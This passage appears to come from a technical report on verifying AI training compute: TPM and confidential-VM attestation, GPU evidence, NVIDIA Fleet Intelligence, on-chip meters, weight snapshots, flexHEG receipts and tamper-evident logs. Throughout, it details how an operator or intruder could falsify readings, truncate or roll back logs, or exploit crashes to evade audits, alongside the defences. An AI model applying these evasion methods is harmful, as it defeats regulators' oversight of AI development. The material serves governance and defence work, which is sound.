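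A verifier can also approve software by its signer instead of its digest. This greatly reduces upkeep, since a new version from the same supplier passes automatically. However, an old version with a known flaw also passes unless the verifier keeps a list of revoked digests. If the developer signs its own monitoring agent, the signature shows only that the developer approved it.

Someone has to know what the approved software does. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something real, such as an audit. For a compute report, an independent reviewer would need to read the agent's source code, build it and confirm that the result has the approved digest. One review could serve every developer that uses the same agent.

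### Tying a compute report to the TPM

Suppose the developer and the auditor agree on a system image containing the kernel, the GPU driver and the monitoring agent with its settings. The boot loader measures the image as a whole, so the order in which programs later start doesn't affect the digest.

Each host's TPM then creates a signing key for compute readings. The key's policy allows signing only while the chosen PCRs hold the approved values. The TPM uses its attestation key to certify the signing key's properties, so the auditor can check the policy and confirm that the private key can't leave the chip. If the developer boots the image with the dishonest agent, the toy register ends at 755 instead of 416, so the TPM will not sign with that key.

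The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework* (2025) calls this *implicit attestation*, because the host's ability to use the key is evidence of its state. An auditor who receives a signed reading months later can therefore learn something about the host's state when it signed, without having requested a quote that day. Regular quotes are still useful because they show the full list of measured software and when the host rebooted.

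The policy limits use of the key to a host in the approved state, but it doesn't restrict which program on that host uses the key. If an administrator can log in to the approved system and run other programs, one of them could get a false reading signed. To prevent this, the agreed image would have to reserve the key for the agent and block unapproved programs and administrator logins. Developers may well resist these restrictions, because their engineers often need this access to fix problems during a training run. Updates are easier to accommodate, because a TPM policy can name a public key, such as the auditor's, whose holder may approve new PCR values. The signing key then stays usable after an approved update.

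The agent also needs to show that nobody has discarded recent readings. It can keep them in a log and regularly produce a *log head*, a short digest that commits to every entry so far. It can then extend each log head into a permanent register in the TPM, so that the register commits to the whole sequence, or increment a monotonic counter for each log head and include the new value in the signed log head.

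When the auditor sends a nonce, the TPM can sign it together with the counter's current value. If the counter starts at zero and rises by one with each log head, every ten minutes, it reaches 8,640 after 60 days. If the operator's latest log head is number 8,200, then 440 are missing, perhaps because the operator restored an old copy of the log. The TPM can apply the same PCR policy to the counter, so that unapproved software can't raise it and make a complete log look incomplete. Repeated writing wears out a TPM's permanent memory, so it is better to raise the counter every few minutes than for every reading.

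If all the checks pass, the verifier knows the following, subject to the conditions on the right.

| What the verifier knows | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| A particular TPM signed the quote after the verifier sent the nonce. | The manufacturer certified a genuine TPM, and its private keys are still secret. |
| The TPM received exactly the digests in the event log, in that order, since its last reset. | The hash function is sound. |
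| The host loaded the software that those digests identify. | The first code measured correctly, the TPM belongs to that host, and nobody reset it separately or fed it false digests. |
| The TPM signed each log head while its PCRs held approved values. | The TPM enforced the key's policy. |
| The operator has supplied every log head up to the counter's current value. | The approved agent raised the counter once for each log head. |

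If the log entry reads "utilisation: 18%", a quote showing the agreed software means that the agreed agent recorded 18%, provided that only the agent could use the signing key and nobody changed the software in memory after the host measured it. This is a large improvement against an early intruder or a software-only operator, who could otherwise replace the agent or the driver unnoticed. But the agent got its value from the GPU, which has its own processor and firmware. The Trusted Computing Group notes that graphics accelerators and other complex components in a server often have separate roots of trust. A quote about the host's software therefore doesn't by itself establish what firmware the GPU was running.

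## Attestation of confidential virtual machines, GPUs and on-chip meters

A verifier that relies on a TPM quote to trust a compute reading has to approve all the host software that could have changed the reading. On a cloud server, that software includes the provider's management tools and the hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Both change often, and the provider may not want an outside auditor to study them.

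Newer processors and GPUs can protect one part of a machine from the rest, so the verifier needs reference values only for the protected part. Unless someone defeats the hardware, an intruder who controls the host's other software can interrupt the protected work but can't read or change it.

The size of the protected part depends on what the verifier needs it to do. A program that only signs log heads can be very small, while a monitoring agent also needs an operating system and a GPU driver. The smallest option would be a meter on the AI chip that counts operations and signs the total before any host software handles it, but this is still only a proposal.

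### Confidential virtual machines

A confidential virtual machine shares a server with ordinary software, but the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and keeps the host's software out. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP).

Encryption alone would stop the host from reading the memory, but not from overwriting it or swapping in an old copy. Under TDX, a module signed by Intel controls which memory belongs to which virtual machine, and it runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor can't enter. AMD's processors keep a table of which machine owns each page of memory and block the hypervisor from writing to a confidential machine's pages. Both designs also hide the contents of the processor's registers from the host whenever it takes back control.

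The host still schedules the virtual machine and supplies its disk and network connection, so it can pause a monitoring agent, disconnect it from the network or restart it with an old copy of its disk. Neither technology gives the virtual machine a permanent counter like a TPM's, so the verifier can detect that the operator has restored an old log only if an outside party keeps the latest log head.

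On request, the processor produces an attestation report about the virtual machine. The parts most relevant to a compute audit are similar in the two designs.

| Part of the report | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Software present at launch | A digest of the initial memory | A digest of the initial memory |
| Software loaded later | Four registers that the virtual machine can extend, much like PCRs | No such registers, though a virtual TPM can do the same job |
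| User data | 64 bytes that the virtual machine chooses | 64 bytes that the virtual machine chooses |
| Debugging | A flag for whether the host may inspect the virtual machine | A flag for whether the host may inspect the virtual machine |
| Processor's own firmware | Security version numbers | Security version numbers |

The initial memory often contains little more than the virtual machine's firmware, so the verifier usually also needs digests of the kernel and the agent. It should reject any report with the debug flag on, because debug mode lets the host read and change the virtual machine's memory.

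A verifier can trace the report's signature to the processor's manufacturer. AMD's chips contain a separate security processor, which signs the report with a key derived from a secret in the chip and the versions of its firmware. AMD certifies that key, and the chain of certificates ends in a root key that AMD publishes. Because the key depends on the firmware version, a chip with old, flawed firmware can't sign as though it had the update.

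Intel's route has an extra step, in which the processor attaches a message authentication code to the report that only the same processor can check. A small, isolated Intel program on the same machine checks the code and signs the final report, which Intel also calls a quote. The certificate for the program's signing key leads back through a processor-specific certificate to Intel's root certificate.

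The agent uses the 64 bytes of user data to tie its own records to the report:

1. The agent creates a signing key pair inside the encrypted memory.
2. The verifier sends a 32-byte nonce.
3. The agent hashes its public key together with the latest log head. SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, so the digest and the nonce exactly fill the field.
4. The processor adds the software measurements, and the manufacturer-certified key signs the whole report.
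5. The verifier checks the signature, compares the software measurements with its reference values and recomputes the digest from the public key and log head that the operator supplied.

If everything matches, the verifier knows that software inside the approved virtual machine chose that key and that log head. The agent can then sign readings with the key without requesting a new report each time. If the agent never saves the private key to disk, it must create a new key and obtain a new report after every restart, so the verifier can see when restarts happened.

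Cloud providers sell confidential virtual machines mainly to customers who want to keep their data from the provider. In a compute audit, however, the customer's readings are often the ones in doubt, and the customer normally decides what runs inside the virtual machine. The auditor and the developer would therefore need to agree on a locked-down image, as with a TPM. The advantage is that nobody has to approve the hypervisor or the management tools outside the virtual machine.

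The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have worked on using protected environments to record how a developer trained a model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes EQTY's approach, in which keys in the processor and GPU sign a record of the software first loaded. A temporary key then signs any code or data that the developer loads later. An auditor with the full logs could work out the parameter and token counts from the training code and data instead of relying on the developer's figures, which would make the model formula a much better check. However, the auditor would see a lot of confidential material, and the developer could still train with other software on machines outside the scheme.

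### Evidence from the GPU

The processor's report doesn't cover the GPU, where nearly all the training arithmetic happens. NVIDIA's attestation tools can collect signed evidence from the H100 and its other GPUs of the Hopper generation or later, and from the switches that connect them.

A check starts when software on the host passes a nonce to the GPU through its driver. The GPU signs digests of its firmware and configuration, together with the nonce, using a key unique to that device. A certificate chain links the key to NVIDIA. The driver returns the evidence, which usually goes to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.

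That service compares the digests with *reference integrity manifests*, NVIDIA's lists of reference values, and then issues a signed result. NVIDIA says it generates manifests as part of building each version of the GPU's basic firmware. The driver version has a separate manifest.

Intel (2026) gives a sample result for GPUs of the newer Blackwell generation. For each GPU, it lists a unique identifier and the hardware model, and records that the nonce matched, the certificate was valid, the firmware matched the manifests, secure boot was on and debugging was off. It has no field for utilisation, power or the number of operations, so a GPU can pass every check whether it was training a model or sitting idle.

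Intel warns that a GPU alone is not a complete protected environment, because the driver and the software that decides what work to send to the GPU both run on the host's processor. Intel therefore prefers *composite attestation*, which combines evidence from a confidential virtual machine with evidence from its GPUs. Intel checks the virtual machine's TDX quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA and puts both results in one signed statement. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange keys and encrypt the traffic between them, so the host can't alter it in transit.

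In this arrangement, NVIDIA makes the GPU, publishes the reference values and usually runs the service that applies them. Intel can instead use a local verifier, which still gets its manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no statement, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. An auditor would need a rule for such failures, because some will happen to honest developers, and a dishonest developer could use them as an excuse for a missing statement.

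In April 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that GPU confidential computing did not yet support workloads on more than one GPU. By June 2026, Intel was accepting attestation evidence from up to eight GPUs in a single request and listed the H100 and the Blackwell B200 as validated. NVIDIA's newer Rubin generation was not on the list, though Intel noted that other designs might also work.

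Attesting eight GPUs together doesn't show that the data passing between them is protected. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) notes that the H100 has dedicated hardware to encrypt its connection to the host, and says that confidential computing across several GPUs would probably need similar hardware for NVLink, the faster connection between GPUs. A large training run also sends data between hosts over a network, and successful GPU checks don't show that this traffic is protected either. An auditor therefore needs to find out which connections the confidential mode covers, as well as how many GPUs passed.

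On the H100, confidential mode gives the monitoring agent the best protection, but it also disables the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer secrets from the protected work. The disabled counters include those for tensor-core activity, which give the best utilisation figures.

### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a cloud service operators can stream their readings to, is the most prominent system that sends both GPU attestation and compute readings to an outside party. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

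On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the service, so that US Commerce Department audits can establish which chips they have and where the chips are. NVIDIA says the aim is to combat smuggling. The service also collects utilisation and power readings every minute, which a regulator interested in training compute might want.

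NVIDIA's *Architecture* traces those readings from the GPU through the driver, a management library and DCGM to the agent, and the GPU does not sign them at any point. A separate part of the agent handles attestation evidence. In its source code, NVIDIA's *attestation* (2026), the record for each GPU has fields for the evidence and for the GPU's architecture, certificate, driver version, firmware version and nonce, but none for utilisation or power. NVIDIA documents that the code that assembles data for export takes the readings from a store on the host and the attestation from a separate component.

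When the agent sends data to NVIDIA's service, it authenticates itself with credentials that it obtained during enrolment in exchange for a token from the customer's account. NVIDIA's *Usage* specifies an encrypted connection for enrolment. The credentials tie a reading to an enrolled agent, but they don't show that the agent or the driver beneath it reported the reading accurately. Host software can report a false utilisation of 18% on the same day that the GPU signs genuine evidence about its firmware.

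Readings and attestations also arrive at very different rates. NVIDIA's *Configuration* lists default intervals of one minute for readings and 24 hours for attestation, so there are 1,440 unsigned batches of readings for each signed check. The software allows more frequent attestation, which would shorten the gaps between firmware checks but leave the readings unsigned.

Operators can leave metrics out of the agent's exported data, disable particular monitoring components, turn off attestation or choose which DCGM service supplies the agent's values. If a provider has to use the agent for an audit, the auditor needs to fix these settings in advance and detect any change to them.

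NVIDIA has released the agent's source code, so an auditor can study what it does, but this doesn't show which code a particular host runs. A confidential virtual machine could help with that, but Fleet Intelligence attests only systems with confidential mode turned off, according to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*. Attestation also requires Blackwell or newer GPUs, so an H100 can send readings to Fleet Intelligence but can't be attested by it, even though Intel's composite method supports that chip. An auditor who wanted evidence about the agent could use a TPM to attest the host.

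Fleet Intelligence provides much better evidence of which GPUs an operator has than a spreadsheet does, which makes it a better source for the chip count in the hardware formula. The daily check requires each GPU to sign a new nonce with its own private key, so a copied serial number is not enough to pass.

Location is harder to establish, and the documentation describes no automatic way to infer it. In NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the customer groups machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country, and assigns each machine by hand. Newly enrolled machines appear as unassigned. An operator can also set the zone as a text label during enrolment and overwrite it later. When NVIDIA first announced the service, it said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. The November announcement says the tool verifies location, but CBS News does not explain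 how. NVIDIA also plans to check customers' sites after delivery.

The GPU's signature doesn't show where the chip is, because a chip can sign a nonce from any country with an internet connection. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a method in which a server at a known place sends a challenge, the chip signs it, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means that the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by fibre. An operator can add delay to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. This method is a proposal for future chips, not a description of how Fleet Intelligence works.

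### Signed readings from a meter on the chip

If the GPU signed its readings as well as its firmware evidence, host software could no longer change the readings unnoticed. O'Gara and colleagues call this *compute accounting*. A meter in the chip would count clock cycles or another indicator of activity, ideally inside a protected environment. A security module would create a key pair, and the verifier would receive the public key before the first reading. The chip would then sign the meter's readings with the private key.

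In the running example, each of the 10,000 chips performs about 2.07 × 10^21 operations in 60 days. A verifier could add the signed totals from all the chips to get 2.07 × 10^25. If an administrator changed one chip's total to 9.3 × 10^20, the figure for 18% utilisation, the signature would no longer match. The reading would still pass through the driver, the agent and the database, but a dishonest operator could use them only to withhold it.

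A running total is safer than a series of minute-by-minute averages, because the last signed total includes the work from any missing earlier readings. The chip would have to preserve the total when someone reloads the driver or cuts the power, which NVIDIA's existing energy counter does not do. Each signed reading would also need a nonce or a monotonic counter so that the operator couldn't present an old total as the latest one.

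It is less clear what the meter should count. Clock cycles are easy to count, but operations per cycle vary with the number format and how much of the chip is busy. O'Gara and colleagues leave open which metric to use and how to make it robust against an operator who changes the workload to distort it.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three designs for an on-chip meter:

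- **Many small security blocks.** Thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip would each track an allowance that falls as the chip works. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, the total is 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to deal with many separate blocks, but all of them lie exposed on the chip's surface, with no single protective casing around them.
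- **A separate guarantee processor.** One small processor would monitor the AI chip from inside a shared tamper-proof enclosure. It would be easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but an attacker who compromised it would defeat the whole mechanism.
- **The counters already on the chip.** The H100 can already count operations, instructions, memory accesses and power, so this option would cost least. Ansari considers it the weakest against a hostile operator, because NVIDIA built the counters for debugging and software can reach them through firmware interfaces.

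### Shavit's weight snapshots

Even a perfect meter could not distinguish a large training run from thousands of smaller jobs, so a developer could report the correct total and falsely attribute part of it to excluded research. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed recording what the chips were running instead of how heavily they were used.

During training, each chip's memory holds part of the model's weights. At random moments, the chip's firmware would pause the work, copy those weights to the operator's storage, and compute a digest of the copy. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew it in advance could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

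The firmware would either store the digest in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. In the second case, the chip couldn't resume work until the server acknowledged receipt. The developer would keep the weights, but the digest would commit the developer to them.

For each snapshot, the developer would later have to supply a record of the training run that produced it, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. The verifier would check that training from this record leads to weights with the recorded digest. Shavit considers it plausible that a developer could not invent a different run that arrives at the same weights, because there are astronomically many possible sets of weights. After accepting the record, the verifier can use it to calculate the run's training compute.

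Shavit did not expect remote reports from the chips to be enough against a well-resourced operator, who could tamper with the hardware. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips, comparing serial numbers, reading the stored digests and looking for physical damage. The sample can be small when the training run is large.

Suppose the developer in the running example owns 100,000 chips and the verifier has a complete list of them. The run uses 10,000, and each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average. The run passes 10^25 operations on day 29, so a snapshot from any of the last 30 days is evidence of a model above the threshold. A chip in the run has a 95% chance of taking at least one in that time (1 − e^−3), so a chip chosen at random from the 100,000 has a 9.5% chance of holding one. The chance that none of *n* inspected chips holds one is about 0.905^*n*. Inspecting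 24 chips brings this below 10%.

Checking the developer's record may be the hardest part. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, and the result might not match exactly because of small hardware differences. Developers would also refuse to hand over their data and model, so the checks would have to work without revealing either. Shavit treats these as open problems.

Training programs store weights in different parts of memory, so the chip's firmware needs a way to locate them. The same chips also run other work, such as climate models, and Shavit found no straightforward way for them to detect training. Until someone solves that problem, some chips would need exemptions, and the scheme's guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer allowed the verifier to monitor.

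### Receipts from a guarantee processor

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), which would track computation as it moves between chips. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor between the chip and everything outside. This processor could observe, encrypt and sign the data that enters and leaves. Its design would be open source so that parties who distrust each other could all inspect it.

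Counting operations this way is difficult because chips constantly exchange results. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a chip that performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip keeps a single total and adds whatever total comes with incoming data, the first chip adds 3,000 to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations. Two chips that repeatedly exchanged results would quickly inflate the count.

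Their solution is a log with a separate entry for every chip. When a chip sends data, its guarantee processor attaches the whole log. The receiving processor compares the logs entry by entry and keeps the larger number for each chip instead of adding the two numbers. The following table extends the example with another 500 operations by chip A at the end.

| Step | Log at chip A | Log at chip B | Chip A's figure with a single total |
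|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty | 2,000 |
| A sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 2,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 5,000 |
| A performs another 500 | A: 2,500; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 5,500 |

Chip A's log now correctly adds up to 3,500. Chip B's log still adds up to 3,000, which is correct for any result that B exports, because A's last 500 operations couldn't have affected that result. When data leaves the cluster, the guarantee processor attaches a signed certificate containing the log, which records the computing behind that result. An auditor with certificates from both chips would again take the larger entry for each chip and get 3,500, whereas adding the two logs' totals would give 6,500.

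Petrie and Aarne estimate that the logs for a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes, so the 10,000 chips in the running example would need about 300 kilobytes. A guarantee processor could also certify that the total is below a threshold without revealing the total or the individual entries.

An operator might try to hide earlier work by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as ordinary data. To prevent this, each chip starts from a power cycle that clears its memory, and the log records a digest of any data from outside. An auditor could then check where that data came from, for example by confirming that people wrote it. Alternatively, the system could accept outside data only after a delay. If a run had to stop at 10^26 operations and wait three months before its result could re-enter, reaching 10^27 this way would take more than two years.

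The receipts would not exactly match the European Commission's definition of training compute. They would include recomputation, which the definition excludes. They would also miss the compute used to generate synthetic data that was discarded without leaving the chip, although the definition includes it. A regulator would have to adjust either the receipts or the definition.

The method adds up the chips' counts correctly but doesn't establish that each count is right. Petrie and Aarne assume that the guarantee processor can keep an accurate local count. They suggest that it could use performance counters, inspect the programs sent to the chip or estimate the count from power use. To rely less on the AI chip, the guarantee processor could repeat a random fraction of the calculations and compare the results. They estimate that checking the work of one of the 192 main processing blocks on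 a Blackwell chip would take roughly 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

### How far off the meters are

Confidential virtual machines and GPU attestation are commercial products, but Ansari rates on-chip metering as still requiring research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The closest existing work is a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power readings, but it demonstrates only one possible source of data for a guarantee processor, not the full system of enclosures and receipts.

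Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If the manufacturers had started in December 2026, the changeover would be complete between 2030 and 2034.

Retrofitting could be faster. Petrie and Aarne prefer the network card that connects each server's chips to the rest of the cluster, because it already handles the traffic that a guarantee processor would need to inspect. Companies other than the chip's manufacturer can also supply the card. Amazon, for example, uses its own in servers built around NVIDIA's chips. Equipment added later is easier to disconnect than a circuit inside the chip, so it would need its own secure enclosure.

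NVIDIA could probably provide signed activity measurements sooner, with a firmware update alone. Its GPUs already have activity counters and sign evidence about themselves, so in principle an update could include the counter values in that evidence. Only NVIDIA could make this change, because the GPUs accept only firmware that it has signed. Ansari would use repurposed counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud providers cooperate, and reserve enclosed guarantee processors for cases that need more assurance.

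## Protecting log entries from later alteration

Until chips sign their own totals, compute readings will be stored for months in databases that an administrator can edit. Signing the entries isn't enough, because an intruder who takes over the host usually gets the signing key too. But a machine can protect the records it made before the intrusion. With that protection, an auditor who learns in May that someone broke into a cluster in April can still rely on the readings from March.

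### Linked timestamps

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) introduced the basic technique as a way to prove when a document was written. A customer sends a digest of the document to a time-stamping service, which returns a signed certificate containing the time, the digest and a hash that links the certificate to the previous one. Each certificate therefore depends on all the earlier ones. Even a service that colludes with a customer can't insert a certificate for a back-dated document, because other customers hold the certificates on either side, and the later one is already linked to the earlier one.

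A log can use the same structure, known as a *hash chain*. The host joins each new entry to the previous link and hashes the result to make the next link, just as a TPM extends a PCR. The latest link is the log head. The toy hash function from the measured-boot example, which takes remainders after division by 997, can illustrate this. Suppose a host records utilisation of 41%, 39%, 40% and 42%, and someone later changes the second reading to 18%.

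| Entry | Original reading | Link | Altered reading | Recomputed link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 041 | 41 | 041 |
| 2 | 39 | 162 | 18 | 141 |
| 3 | 40 | 526 | 40 | 463 |
| 4 | 42 | 623 | 42 | 434 |

If the culprit changes only the reading, the second link no longer matches. But computing the links requires no secret, so whoever holds the log can quickly recalculate all of them. Both versions in the table are then internally consistent, and only someone who already has the original head, 623, can tell which is false. A hash chain that a developer keeps and shows to nobody until the audit is therefore almost no evidence that the log is unaltered.

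Haber and Stornetta say in a later abstract, *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, that the security of such schemes depends partly on certain hash values being reliably available. Printing them in a newspaper is one way to make them so. The company Surety has used the technique since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). To rewrite the chain unnoticed, Surety would have to replace every copy of the newspaper.

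### Keys that the host erases

A host can also protect old entries with a secret key, as long as it destroys the key before an intruder arrives. Bellare and Yee first defined this property for audit logs in the 1990s, according to Ma and Tsudik in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. It is called *forward security*. The host uses a new key for each entry, as follows:

1. It computes a message authentication code for entry *i* with the key K_i and stores this tag with the entry.
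2. It computes the next key, K_(i+1) = H(K_i).
3. It erases K_i.

Anyone with K_1 can calculate all the later keys, so a verifier needs to store only that key. Going backwards from K_3 to K_2 would require reversing the hash function, which nobody knows how to do in practice.

Suppose an intruder takes control of the host just after it writes the third reading but before it erases K_3. The intruder wants the whole log to show 18%.

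| Entry | Reading | Key when the intruder arrives | What the intruder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | K_1 is gone | Delete the entry, but not forge a tag for 18% |
| 2 | 39% | K_2 is gone | Delete the entry, but not forge a tag for 18% |
| 3 | 40% | K_3 is still in memory | Replace the reading with 18% and give it a valid tag |
| 4 | Not yet written | K_4 = H(K_3) | Write 18% with a valid tag |

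If the intruder changes all four readings, the auditor's check fails on the first two. If the intruder changes only the last two, the log shows 41%, 39%, 18% and 18%, and the auditor can't detect the change from the tags, which are all valid. The first two readings are still accurate. If the host had erased K_3 a moment earlier, the third reading would have been protected too.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a design that combines these keys with a hash chain. When the host opens a log, it commits the first key to a trusted machine elsewhere, so an intruder can't later delete the whole log and claim that it never existed. The host also encrypts each entry with a key that depends on the entry's type, so the trusted machine can let a particular reader see only some types. In a compute audit, this could let an auditor read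 the utilisation figures without seeing the names of the developer's projects.

Schneier and Kelsey point out that no method can protect entries written after an attacker takes over the host, since the host will then record whatever the attacker wants. They also note that cryptography can't stop anyone from deleting a log, though it can help someone else notice the deletion. If the host has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine, they add, it can simply send each entry there as it is made.

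Their scheme assumes that the host is honest at the start, which is reasonable when the operator is the victim of an intrusion. It doesn't protect against a dishonest operator who controls the software from the first day, because that operator can keep a copy of K_1 instead of erasing it, then calculate every later key and rewrite the entire log. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) reports the same limit for a system that seals records of what AI agents did.

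Attestation can narrow this gap. If an approved agent creates K_1 inside a confidential virtual machine and sends it encrypted to the auditor, the operator never has the key. The driver can still give the agent false values.

Sharing K_1 with the auditor lets the auditor forge entries too, though this is a smaller problem. Ma and Tsudik avoid it by using digital signatures, where the private key changes after each entry but the public key stays the same. On a 1.73 GHz laptop, the three versions of their scheme took between 6 and 30 milliseconds to sign an entry and update the key. That would be far too slow for logging everything an operating system does, but the delay would be negligible for a monitoring agent that signs one batch of readings a minute.

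### Deleted entries and restored copies

After breaking in, an intruder can delete the newest entries and leave the rest untouched, an attack called *truncation*. The remaining entries still have valid tags, so checking the tags doesn't show whether the log is complete. In the example, a log containing only the first two readings passes every check.

Ma and Tsudik point out that earlier forward-secure schemes, including Schneier and Kelsey's, let an intruder delete entries from the end of a log undetected because no single tag covered the whole log. They considered having the host write entries at a fixed rate, so that the verifier would know how many to expect, but rejected this because most logs record irregular events. Compute readings, however, are regular. At one batch a minute, a host should produce 86,400 batches in 60 days, so a shorter log needs an explanation. The intruder can't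 forge the missing entries, because the keys for them no longer exist.

Ma and Tsudik also found that a verifier who checks only the tag on the last link of the hash chain can miss an altered entry, even though that link depends on all the earlier entries. An intruder who has the current key can change an old reading, recompute the links and produce a valid tag for the new last link. The verifier can detect the false reading only by checking the old tags one by one. An auditor who samples a log to save time could easily make the mistake of checking only the last tag.

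Their remedy is *aggregate authentication*. Instead of keeping a tag for each entry, the host folds every new tag into a running one:

aggregate_new = H(aggregate_old || tag)

The host then erases the old aggregate and the individual tag. After four readings, it has one aggregate that covers all four. An intruder who wants to cut the log back to two readings needs the aggregate from after the second reading, but the host has erased it, and recreating it would require K_1 and K_2. The host also writes a special entry when it opens the log and another when it closes it, so that an intruder can't present an interrupted log as a finished one.

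Aggregation also saves storage, but a single altered or missing entry makes the whole log fail verification, and the auditor cannot tell which of 86,400 batches to distrust.

It also doesn't protect against *rollback*, in which someone restores an older saved state. A backup made after the second reading contains two entries and the correct aggregate for them. If it also contains K_3, whoever restores it can write new third and fourth readings with valid tags. Forward security depends on the host erasing its keys, but an operator who can copy the disk or memory that holds them can restore them later. Because the backup is genuine, the verifier can detect the rollback only by learning from another source that a newer version existed.

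A TPM's monotonic counter can provide that evidence. The other defence is to deposit the log head with an outsider at regular intervals. In the running example, if 1,250 hosts each deposited a 32-byte head every ten minutes, they would send the auditor about 350 megabytes over 60 days. The heads would reveal nothing about the developer's work if the agent mixed in a random string, as in any commitment.

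Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines could also deposit heads with one another. An intruder would then have to take over many hosts to rewrite one host's log. A dishonest operator already controls all of its own hosts, so for an audit, at least some heads have to be deposited outside the company.

Outside deposits are useful even against an operator who controls all the software. The run in the example passes 10^25 operations on day 29. Suppose the developer had meant to stay below the threshold and recorded its utilisation honestly until then. By day 30 the auditor has the heads for the first 29 days, and the developer can't lower those readings without contradicting the heads. To report a false total undetected, the developer would have had to start falsifying readings before it knew the run would pass the threshold.

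### Crashes

If a host crashes before saving its newest log entries or its latest aggregate, verification fails just as it would after an attack. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) counts these false alarms among the main weaknesses of tamper-evident logs, because administrators cannot easily tell a crash from an attack. At the failure rate of a 100,000-GPU cluster, there could be dozens of these false alarms a day.

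An intruder can attack a log by deleting entries and then deliberately crashing the machine. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) reports that Blass and Noubir, who first described this *crash attack*, showed that all existing secure logs were vulnerable to it. Blass and Noubir's own system, SLiC, encrypts the entries and shuffles their order in the file, which makes it hard to remove specific ones.

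If the agent deposits heads every ten minutes, crashes can explain only a small error in a compute total. Each crash puts at most ten minutes of one host's readings in doubt, or about 0.01% of a 60-day log. To bring the running example below 10^25 operations, the developer would have to lose more than half of all its readings, and no auditor should accept a loss that large as accidental.

### The interval before protection

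All of these methods protect an entry only after the logging program receives it. On Linux, the kernel first puts a record of each event in a queue, and the logging program collects it later. Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020) found in *Logging to the Danger Zone* that this took between 25 and 250 milliseconds. An intruder who gained full control within that time could remove the evidence of the break-in from the queue. The researchers demonstrated this with a realistic attack that normally left 176 records.

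*Logging to the Danger Zone* presents KennyLoggings, a system in which the kernel computes an integrity tag for each record as soon as it creates the record, before queuing it. An intruder can still delete the record, but the auditor can detect the loss. Tagging added 340 nanoseconds per event. Programs that generate many log entries ran 8% to 11% slower, according to the paper's abstract.

KennyLoggings saves time by calculating 200,000 keys in advance and keeping them in memory, which gives an attacker 3.2 megabytes of secrets to look for. QuickLog2, presented by Hoang, Wu and Yuan in *Faster Yet Safer*, needs only 48 bytes. It also replaces the individual entries' tags with one aggregate tag, which protects against truncation. QuickLog2 signed a 256-byte entry in 205 nanoseconds, compared with 362 for KennyLoggings.

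HardLog stores log entries on a separate device, where the host can add entries but not erase them. Ahmad and colleagues built a prototype from a small commercial circuit board connected by USB. Sending every record immediately would be too slow, so HardLog sorts events by how likely they are to give an attacker control. Before the host starts a program or changes a user's permissions, it waits until the device has stored all the records so far. Other records reach the device within 15 milliseconds. The average slowdown was 6.3%. Because the device keeps the entries themselves, not just proof that they existed, investigators can read them after an attack, and crashes don't cause false alarms. The design assumes that nobody physically tampers with the device, so it isn't meant to protect the logs from an operator with physical access.

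*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system that returns to computing tags in the kernel but with much less overhead. Each processor core has its own key and aggregate, so the cores don't have to wait for one another. Nitro also shortens the entries, which averaged 24 bytes in one test, compared with 850 for the standard Linux logger. It periodically saves an encrypted copy of the aggregate so that the auditor can find the last point up to which the log is intact. Without the encryption, an intruder could read an old aggregate, cut the log back to that point and present it as complete.

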